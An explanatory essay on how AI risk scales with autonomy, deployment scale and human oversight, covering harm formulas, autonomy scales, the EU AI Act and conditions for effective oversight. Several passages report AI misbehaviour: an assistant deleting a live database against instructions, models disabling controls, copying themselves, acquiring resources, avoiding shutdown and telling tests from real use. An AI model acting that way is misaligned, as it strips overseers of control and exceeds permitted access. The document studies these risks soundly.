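# How risk from AI systems changes with autonomy, deployment scale and human oversight

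## Autonomy, deployment scale and oversight, and how they enter a calculation of risk

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now run programs, edit records, send messages and spend money, often after a person has given only a general instruction. People often claim that such systems become more dangerous as they act with less instruction, are used more widely and are watched less closely. The preamble to the EU AI Act contains a version of this claim. According to its *Recital 110*, large-scale risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and the model's level of autonomy also influences them, though the recital does not specify whether more autonomy raises or lowers them.

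Hardly anyone doubts that the claim is sometimes true, but people disagree about how large each effect is and whether having a person watch an AI system lowers the risk.

A shop that uses AI to handle refunds shows how autonomy, deployment scale and oversight each affect risk. If the system drafts each refund and a clerk sends it, an error loses money only if the clerk misses it. If the system has the autonomy to pay refunds itself, the money is gone as soon as it makes an error. At a larger deployment scale, ten thousand shops that use the same system can repeat the same error ten thousand times. The number of errors caught also depends on oversight, because a manager who reads every refund before payment will catch errors that a manager who glances at a monthly total will miss.

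### What the terms mean

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses a model directing its own process and use of tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, which makes it awkward to ask whether an agent is safer under close supervision. A plainer definition that avoids this problem is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages.

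Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person directing or approving them. Published scales, such as the five-level scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026), range from a person approving every action to no one reviewing individual actions.

Deployment scale is how much people use a system, counted in users, actions or copies running at once. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) count the people who interact with a model directly. By that measure, an engineer who leaves a thousand agents running overnight is one user, while a count of running copies would give a thousand.

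Human oversight means people monitoring a system, with the power to stop, correct or override it. With a human in the loop, each action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and may intervene, so an action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

Visibility is how much people can find out about what a system has done, what it is doing, and why. Oversight needs visibility, but visibility does not guarantee oversight, since a company may keep complete logs that nobody reads. Conversely, an employee may have a stop button but no idea what the system is doing.

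Ordinary harms, such as a wrong refund, a deleted file or a leaked address, are frequent and limited, while catastrophic harms, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, are rare and enormous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish permanent disasters from those that societies recover from, and they stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not establish the next. Röttger and colleagues think that wide use of a model does not plausibly cause catastrophes by itself, although its smaller harms, such as gradually spreading a political bias, are almost certainly happening already. They exclude models that run infrastructure, hospitals or financial systems, where that conclusion would be harder to defend.

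### Ability, permission and reliability

What an AI system can do, what its operators allow it to do and how reliably it does it vary separately, though talk of "powerful" AI tends to conflate them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that treats autonomy as a design decision, gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which does large numbers of sums all day without supervision. This agent has a great deal of autonomy but little power to affect anything. Another agent may have many tools and still stop to ask its user for feedback.

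Greater ability does not guarantee reliability either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. They measured whether each model gave similar results on repeated runs, coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and could predict its own failures. Over those 24 months, success rates rose noticeably faster than these measures of reliability.

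People grant an AI system permission both through instructions and through the access its software gives it, and the two can conflict. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding service, deleted a company's live database against its instructions, because it still had the access to do so. Read-only access would have prevented that accident however unreliable the assistant was.

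### The expected-harm formula

A simple formula puts these quantities together:

**expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × share of harmful actions not caught × severity**

Expected harm is the average harm over a long run, and severity is the damage that remains from an uncaught action after people have repaired what they can. Deployment scale mostly determines the number of actions. Reliability affects the chance that an action is harmful, and access limits how severe the harm can be. Oversight and visibility determine the share of harmful actions that are not caught. Autonomy is harder to assign to one factor, because a more autonomous system takes more steps per instruction and also passes fewer of them to a person for approval.

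Variants of this formula are standard. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a chain of events starts by the chance that it runs to its end and by the resulting damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product of volume, probability and harm, but subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. This matters when comparing AI with human work, because clerks also make wrong refunds.

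Suppose the refund system takes ten million actions a day across all its shops, and one in 100,000 is harmful. That gives 100 harmful actions a day. If checks catch 90 percent of them, 10 get through.

If use grows tenfold, to 100 million actions a day, and the overstretched checks catch only 50 percent of harmful actions, then 500 of the 1,000 harmful actions get through. That is fifty times as many as before, although the system itself is no worse. Volume accounts for a factor of ten, and the rise in the share that slips past the checks, from 10 percent to 50, accounts for a factor of five. A drop in the catch rate from 99 percent to 90 looks modest but lets through ten times as much harm.

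The claim that wider use makes AI "more dangerous" is ambiguous, because it can refer to total harm or to harm per action. If the catch rate in this example had stayed at 90 percent, total harm would have risen tenfold, as would useful work, but harm per action would have stayed at one uncaught case per million actions. Each action became riskier only because the checks became weaker.

### The chance of at least one event

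For very serious harms the average matters less than whether the event happens at all. If each action has a chance *q* of causing the event, the chance that one action passes without it is 1 − *q*. For *N* independent actions in a row that chance is (1 − *q*)^*N*, and so:

**chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N***

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each trial, the chance that it occurs at least once in a million independent trials is about 63 percent. The chance is below 100 percent because the event occurs once per million trials only on average, so some runs of a million trials have two or three events and others have none. With ten million trials, the chance exceeds 99.99 percent.

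US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), writing in their own names, apply the same formula to the steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They state that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the chance of a harmful one, but their formula gives slightly less than double. With a 0.4 percent chance per step, 12 steps carry a 4.7 percent chance of at least one harmful action, and 24 steps carry 9.2 percent. More steps add risk, but if long unsupervised runs are disproportionately dangerous, something else must be the cause, such as errors that build on earlier ones.

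Even a safety limit that looks strict can also allow many failures at high volume. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents, each session still has about a 0.066 percent chance of a large, irreversible payment even with human review. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 such payments. Aviation regulators use far smaller numbers. Murray and colleagues note that US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

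### Correlated failure

The 63 percent calculation assumed independent trials, but copies of one AI model are not independent. They share its weaknesses, so one bad update or misleading web page can affect all of them. Correlated failure is when many copies or systems fail together from the same cause.

Correlation between harmful actions can leave their average number unchanged. At its original size, the refund system lets through 10 harmful actions on an average day. If these are independent, the worst day of a typical year brings about 20. But the yearly total of 3,650 could also occur on a single day, with none on the other 364. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but a business that can absorb 20 bad refunds in a day may not survive thousands.

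Nagaraj and Lee express the same point in money by calculating the reserve each simulated agent would need to cover its recoverable losses in all but the worst 1 percent of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, light losses for some offset heavy losses for others, and the figure drops to $153 per agent. If the 256 agents share one underlying model, it drops only to $782. The inputs were chosen for illustration, so the fivefold gap is not an estimate for any real fleet, but the reserve is larger with a shared model because the agents' losses then have a common cause.

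Correlated errors also make it harder for someone wrongly rejected by one system to succeed with another. Suppose that three banks each wrongly reject one good loan applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all three reject only one good applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model, they all reject the same one in ten, and applying to the other two does not help. For this reason, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) emphasizes the probability of joint failure over each model's own error rate. Developing systems separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that even programs people wrote independently have failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

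### Where the formula breaks down

Multiplying four averages gives the correct expected loss only if the factors vary independently, and often they do not. An attacker who takes over an agent can at once make harmful actions more likely, hide the evidence and reach further into the company's systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3 percent of which came under such an attack. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true expected loss was $1,775. Of the worst 1 percent of sessions, 98 percent were under attack.

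Oversight also depends on the other factors. The catch rate in the refund example fell as volume grew because reviewers have limited hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a slower effect, in which long use of AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it. A catch rate measured in the first month may therefore not hold in the twelfth. Wide use could also improve oversight, since it brings in more error reports and more money for checks. The formula does not show which effect is stronger.

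Severity poses a different problem because it has no natural upper limit. Ten bad refunds a day at $100 each and a daily one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion both give an expected loss of $1,000 a day. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to "probability times consequence" for this reason. They held that risk is the whole curve relating each level of damage to its probability, and that the average of the curve gives too little information. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would still average well.

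The average harm may be impossible to measure. If events that do ten times as much damage are always less than ten times as rare, the largest events contribute most to expected harm, and those events are missing from the records. Years of data on refund errors would then be almost no help in estimating the total.

Nagaraj and Lee draw a stronger conclusion about irreversible harm. They argue that monitoring cannot make it acceptable and that the only solution is prevention, which means giving the system no way to take the action. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which is close to assuming the result, and a person who must approve a payment before it is sent can intercept it. The simulation is more persuasive. In it, a reviewer blocks nine in ten of the harmful actions that come up for review, but the rest still add up to hundreds of irreversible payments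 a year.

### The competing views

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about which factor matters most and what can change it. Some argue that risk grows as people hand over control, because agents become harder to monitor and correct in practice as they gain autonomy and tools (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026). Others think that human oversight keeps AI acceptably safe if the oversight matches the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly recommends human decisions at chosen points and looser approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. Sceptics, including Mitchell and colleagues, reply that much of this oversight exists on paper but rarely changes what the system does. Some would rely less on human approval, arguing that automated checks can examine every action at a volume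 no group of reviewers could handle.

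## The view that risk grows as people hand over control

Long before AI agents existed, engineers ranked machines by how much control they took over from people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it, and a similar scale now guides regulation of self-driving cars.

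These scales describe how a person and a machine divide the work. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use one to argue that people face more risk the more control they give up, and that developers should not build agents at the top level.

### What passes to the system at each level

Their scale ranks agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. In ordinary software, programmers write functions, such as "look up an order" or "pay a refund", and set when each one runs. Higher on the scale, the model determines more of this.

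| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
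| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Nothing |

In the refund shop, a router would send a customer's message down either the refund path or the complaints path. A multi-step agent would look up the order, pay the refund, write to the customer and stop when the case seemed closed. It could use only the functions programmers had given it. A fully autonomous agent could write and run a new program to handle a problem nobody had foreseen.

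To judge the downsides of each increase in autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research. From these they identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage, including safety, privacy, accuracy and security, and assessed how greater autonomy affects each one.

The argument about accuracy starts with a simple processor, whose factual errors a reader can check and correct. A router may take a wrong path, but its records show where, and people can reverse the step. Errors in a tool call usually produce a clear failure message, though fixing them may take an expert. A multi-step agent builds on its earlier errors, which makes them harder to find, and a fully autonomous agent may act on an entirely fictional situation that nobody can check. Even if the underlying model is equally error-prone throughout, an error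 can affect more of the work before a person notices it as autonomy increases.

On safety, they argue that a guardrail covers only what its designer foresaw, while an agent can combine individually harmless actions into a harmful one. An agent that works through a computer's screen and mouse can also do whatever its user can, including deleting files or spending money without setting off an alarm. Privacy suffers because a useful agent needs access to calendars, contacts and messages, and one breach can expose all of them. One harm can also lead to others. If an attacker hijacks an agent and extracts confidential information, the attacker can use it to ruin the user's finances and identify the next people to attack.

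Mitchell and colleagues also expect agents with more autonomy to help more and, if they are accurate, to save more time. But they find no clear benefit in making agents fully autonomous, and they conclude that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

### Why the line falls at self-written code

At the four lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can remove a dangerous function or block the agent from contacting outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code. Developers cannot review that code in advance, and some of it might get around their restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues set the top level apart because of this potential to override human control.

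Their table and their written definition put the line in different places. The table places any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include the coding agents that many programmers now use every day. The definition covers only code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, would stay below the line, and its safety would depend on how well the sandbox contains it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents and found such confinement documented for only nine.

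An agent can have open-ended power even if it has very few functions. With a web browser, an agent that can only click and type can do much of what a person can do at a desk.

### Systems that set their own goals

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues define full autonomy by a system's goals rather than its code. They use three levels that Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, one at level 2 also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. They consider a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks "responsible human oversight", and they do not object to AI with less autonomy than that.

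Several of their twelve arguments concern AI in general. Biased training data, for example, does harm whether or not a person approves each action. They also cite OECD counts of AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose past 600 from February 2023. That rise came soon after the launch of ChatGPT, which at the time could only answer in text, so wider use and closer press attention may explain it better than autonomy does.

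Their argument that AI may sidestep human control is stronger, because sidestepping control threatens every kind of oversight at once. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which leading models, strongly prompted to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. If a system can do that, people cannot count on restoring oversight after something goes wrong. Adewumi and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to its answer, so a reviewer who reads it could miss an attempt to disable controls.

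These experiments fit the three levels poorly, however, because the models were pursuing a goal that people had given them, and the danger came from how they pursued it. Adewumi and colleagues partly concede this when they write that level 2 weapons without responsible oversight would be enough for an existential threat. Based on their own evidence, level 3 seems too high a threshold.

They also answer six counterarguments. One is that progress would be faster without people. They reply that people who no longer contribute lose their sense of value. That may be true, but the reply ignores how delay harms everyone who would have benefited sooner.

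A more serious counterargument is that other safety measures already provide enough protection. OpenAI had more than 100 outside experts probe its GPT-4o model for weaknesses before release, and Anthropic trains its models on written principles. Adewumi and colleagues reply that such measures do not guarantee safety. Human oversight does not guarantee it either, so the useful comparison is between two imperfect protections. Adewumi and colleagues offer no measurements of how well oversight works and leave its design to developers in each field.

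Some philosophers deny that AI could become fully autonomous, because they think a rational system would never change its final goal. Adewumi and colleagues follow Totschnig in replying that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence. Even if the philosophers are right, a system that could never give up a badly chosen goal might be just as dangerous as a fully autonomous one.

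### From lost review to catastrophe

When people hand over control, they usually check the work less often. Suppose the refund agent takes an action every ten seconds. It takes 360 actions between reviews if a clerk checks its work every hour, and 8,640 if the clerk checks once a day. An error near the start of those 8,640 actions can affect all the later ones.

Less frequent reviews also leave less time to repair errors. Suppose the bank can cancel a payment within 30 minutes, bad payments occur evenly through the day, and the clerk spots every one at the next review. The clerk can cancel half of the bad payments with hourly reviews, but only about 2 percent with one review a day. Severity in the expected-harm formula is the damage left after repairs, so it rises even though the agent makes no more errors and the clerk overlooks none.

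An AI agent's access determines how much harm each of its errors can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that edits code in a version-controlled repository, where people can undo its changes, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process, where they cannot. On the engineers' own five-level scale of permitted autonomy, actions at level 3 need human approval, a way to reverse them or a way to limit the damage. At level 4, actions may be irreversible, and nobody approves them individually.

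An emergency stop prevents an agent's next action but does not undo its earlier ones. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), consequential actions may be impossible to undo, and people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale.

A damaging failure of this kind would become a catastrophe only if the damage spread faster than people could contain it or the system resisted correction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists relevant behaviours that researchers have observed in leading models, including copying themselves to other systems, acquiring resources beyond their task and acting to avoid shutdown.

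According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a hazardous process would also have to cause serious effects in the real world, spread widely and survive attempts to stop it, and efforts to recover from the resulting disaster would then have to fail. They also describe a slower route, in which people transfer authority to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take it back. Delegation alone does not mean this has happened, because people may keep the power to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

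Losing review therefore removes one of several barriers, and how much this matters depends on how strong the others are. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes something more radical than a cap on autonomy, a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent at all but could help with research and check the behaviour of other AI systems.

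### Control given up and harm done

Mitchell and colleagues present the link between autonomy and risk as a finding, but their scale ranks agents by how little control people have over them. They define the top level as the one where people have no control left, which explains why they find the greatest loss of control there. They assessed each level by reasoning about published claims, not by counting accidents. Measurement is still needed to establish whether more autonomous agents have done more harm.

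Some of their ratings also differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, they rate the risk from humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy in the main text, but as one that may or may not rise in the appendix.

Moving up the scale also changes several things at once. A multi-step agent typically has less supervision than a router, but also more tools and longer tasks, so any extra damage it does might come from the tools rather than the reduced supervision.

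Giving up control can even reduce harm, because the people who would otherwise do the work make mistakes and take risks themselves. Mitchell and colleagues mention robots that defuse bombs, and software that treats customers the same way whatever its operator's mood. Low autonomy has hazards too, and on one of the scales that Lassiter and Bent review, people already risk relying too heavily on AI at level 1.

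*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument against letting a computer launch missiles, but a weaker one for the scale as a whole, because it involved the conditions under which human control is worth most: a counterattack would have been irreversible, and people had independent information to check. A clerk who sees only the agent's own summary of a refund has no such independent information.

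### Autonomy as a design decision

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how far an agent operates without its user's involvement, whatever it is able to do. They object to treating autonomy as something that comes with ability, as many scales do. One such scale, by Morris and colleagues and described by Lassiter and Bent, links higher levels of autonomy to progress towards AI with general abilities.

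To show this, Feng, McDonald and Zhang keep the model, tools and computer the same and change only the user's role. In each case, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

1. As an operator, the user plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent drafts, and the two divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
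3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. As an approver, the user becomes involved only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's work and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

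On this view, we cannot determine how much control people are giving up just from knowing that AI is becoming more capable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and think the approver role suits large numbers of minor decisions.

They propose "autonomy certificates" so that other developers and auditors know which level a developer has chosen. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. To get one, the developer would give an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, access to the agent and evidence that it behaves at the claimed level and no higher. That body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added, for instance, a tool that could alter a database, they would need to renew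 the certificate.

Their proposed test for assigning an autonomy level is less convincing. Testers would first let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached a chosen success rate. The least human involvement that sufficed would determine the level. But this partly measures ability, which they set out to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that runs without supervision and often fails would need more help to pass, so it could receive a low autonomy level even though it is the kind people should worry about.

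### Who makes the decision, and whether it holds

Mitchell and colleagues can accept much of this. Their view requires only that, with the same model and tools, an agent that never consults anyone gives people fewer chances to stop it, whether or not autonomy and capability rise together. Feng, McDonald and Zhang concede that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They would still allow such agents in closed environments, or where user involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, as it might when the information is too complex for the user to follow. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether developers should build the most autonomous agents under strict conditions or not at all.

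Companies decide how much autonomy their products have, and those that sell convenience have reasons to choose a high level. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied the five user roles to products on the market at the end of 2025. Browser agents operated at levels 4 and 5. With five of the 30 products, users could not easily intervene or redirect the agent once it had started. Four had no documented way to stop the agent. If the documentation is complete, their users had less control than even an observer should have. The level can also change within a single product. ChatGPT ranged from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, and its users might not have realised which requests would lead to real actions.

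Companies sometimes deliberately give an agent less autonomy than its abilities would allow. Zheng and colleagues describe ExxonMobil doing this with a data-engineering agent, and they expect most applications to stay at the lowest three of their five levels. They also object that the five user roles include no procedure for developers to weigh the consequences when they choose a level.

A harder problem for certificates is that an agent may not keep to its design. A certificate records how the agent behaved under test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. An agent that can write and run unrestricted code might also remove the instruction that makes it ask for approval. Its designers would then no longer control how autonomous it is, which gives Mitchell and colleagues a good reason for drawing their line at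 such agents.

The view that risk grows as people hand over control is harder to defend for agents below full autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs its user's approval to do so. If the user can approve with a single click, the two carry similar risks, although they sit at different levels of autonomy. The preference for partly autonomous agents depends on people using the control they keep, even as they lose skill in the way Mitchell and colleagues described in 2026.

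## The view that human oversight matched to risk keeps AI acceptably safe

Most regulators accept autonomous AI and its widespread use, provided that human oversight gets stronger as the possible harm grows. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found repeated calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The EU AI Act turns this view into detailed legal duties.

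### Reach, autonomy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems companies build from them. The number of users matters mainly in the rules for models, while the duty of human oversight applies to systems.

*Recital 110* links a model's systemic risk to its capability, reach and autonomy. Annex XIII gives criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, poses systemic risk. They include its "level of autonomy and scalability", the tools it can use and its number of registered end-users. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. European Commission guidance adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and manage that risk.

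The Act requires human oversight of AI systems only if they are "high-risk", which depends mostly on their purpose. Systems that assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants can qualify. The refund agent probably would not, no matter how autonomous it was or how many shops used it. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements.

Autonomy matters again once a system counts as high-risk, because *Article 14* requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article does not list deployment scale, although a regulator could treat it as part of the risk.

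Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
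- stop the system safely

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in existing financial law.

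### Which duties apply in December 2026

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

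Other parts of the Act are already in force, including bans on practices such as social scoring and the rules for general-purpose models. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act update* by Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator, AKOS.

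Even after the new dates, many older systems will be exempt. If a private bank starts using a loan-scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act therefore provides no evidence so far on whether mandatory oversight reduces harm. A bank may already need to involve a person in loan decisions, because Article 22 of the EU's data protection law limits decisions that software makes alone.

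### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

| Condition | What it means | Closest match in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the outcome | Overriding output, stopping the system |
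| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation and the options | Understanding limits, monitoring, interpreting output |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it through | Deciding to disregard or override output |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Little direct equivalent |

Causal power excludes what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may lose self-control, as they define it, because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Their example of bad intentions is a racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. That person could have all the power and information that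 Article 14 provides for.

Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions as equivalent to moral responsibility, so an overseer who lacks them cannot fairly be blamed. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had a choice. This supports the link with responsibility, but it doesn't show that overseers who feel connected to an outcome can prevent it.

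The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a particular oversight arrangement fails.

### A clerk reviewing a loan refusal

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan, and a clerk must confirm the refusal before the applicant hears of it, so the bank formally has a human in the loop. The applicant has just moved to a better-paid job, but the system used last year's income.

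The clerk has causal power only if she can approve the loan herself or if her objection can change the decision. If an override sends the file to a manager who always follows the system, it is a pseudo-option.

For epistemic access, she needs to see both the income figure the system used and the applicant's new contract. A clear explanation of how the system got from income to refusal would not reveal that the income was out of date. Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mentioning the need to understand a system's output but not its input.

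The order in which she sees information also matters, because a risk score can act as an anchor, drawing her attention to whatever supports it. The bank could ask her to reach her own view before showing her the score. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce anchoring, though people then like the system less.

A reviewer's workload affects both what she can find out and whether she acts on it. If she reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. By late afternoon she may be too tired to pursue a doubt.

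Her intentions depend partly on what the bank rewards. If she approves a loan that goes bad, the default is recorded under her name, but nobody finds out if she confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid. She may also have to write a report for each override, which Sterz and colleagues warn can discourage people from overriding a system even when they should. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating work could encourage better intentions, though those who design the work may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing it badly.

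She needs all four conditions at once, so small gaps add up. If each condition holds for 90 percent of wrong refusals and the gaps are independent, all four hold for only about 66 percent. If the gaps coincide because tiredness causes all of them, the figure could be as high as 90 percent. In both cases, the figure limits how many wrong refusals she can reliably catch.

### Oversight beyond a single decision

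Even an excellent clerk sees only her own files, so she may not notice that the system refuses too many people who have recently changed jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts.

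At the bank, the clerk would correct the refusal and report it. A technical team would compare thousands of refusals, find the outdated income data and fix it. A compliance officer could insist on the fix if the team delayed.

In every layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene and watch what happens. Monitoring works only if signs of trouble are available in time and the overseer notices and understands them. Intervening requires authority, skill and willingness, and the action has to be feasible. Stopping all lending to correct one application, for example, would be possible but far too expensive.

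Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas Sterz and colleagues define it by four conditions the overseer must meet. Under Gaube and colleagues' newer definition, a bank whose overseers met all four conditions could still have to show that fewer people were wrongly refused.

They also distinguish kinds of successful oversight, some harder than others. The easiest is taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A harder one is spotting bad outputs while the system appears to work normally. The hardest is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. That requires the overseer to wrongly stop only a small share of harmless actions, known as a low false alarm rate, because a clerk who reverses good decisions along with bad ones may leave the bank no better off.

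Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template can therefore expose unclear duties, but the researchers did not test whether using it reduced harm.

Proponents of this view also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before deployment. This is a substantial concession, because the view then relies less on human monitoring and more on limiting what the system can do.

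### Matching the type of oversight to the risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a scheme for deciding which type of oversight each system needs. They rate how strongly the AI's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely the error is and how easily someone could detect it. The two ratings give an overall risk level.

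| Influence of the AI | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Strong | Medium | Medium-high | High |

On this view, a human on the loop is enough at low risk. In hospital appointment scheduling, for example, staff step in if something looks wrong. Medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop, such as a teacher who reviews predictions about which students may drop out. High risk calls for a "human in command", who makes the final decision and also controls when and how the organisation uses the AI.

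The scheme is easy to apply, but its results are not always clear. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate bank loans as high-risk and assign them a human in command, yet elsewhere say that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop. They also place medium risk under both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight.

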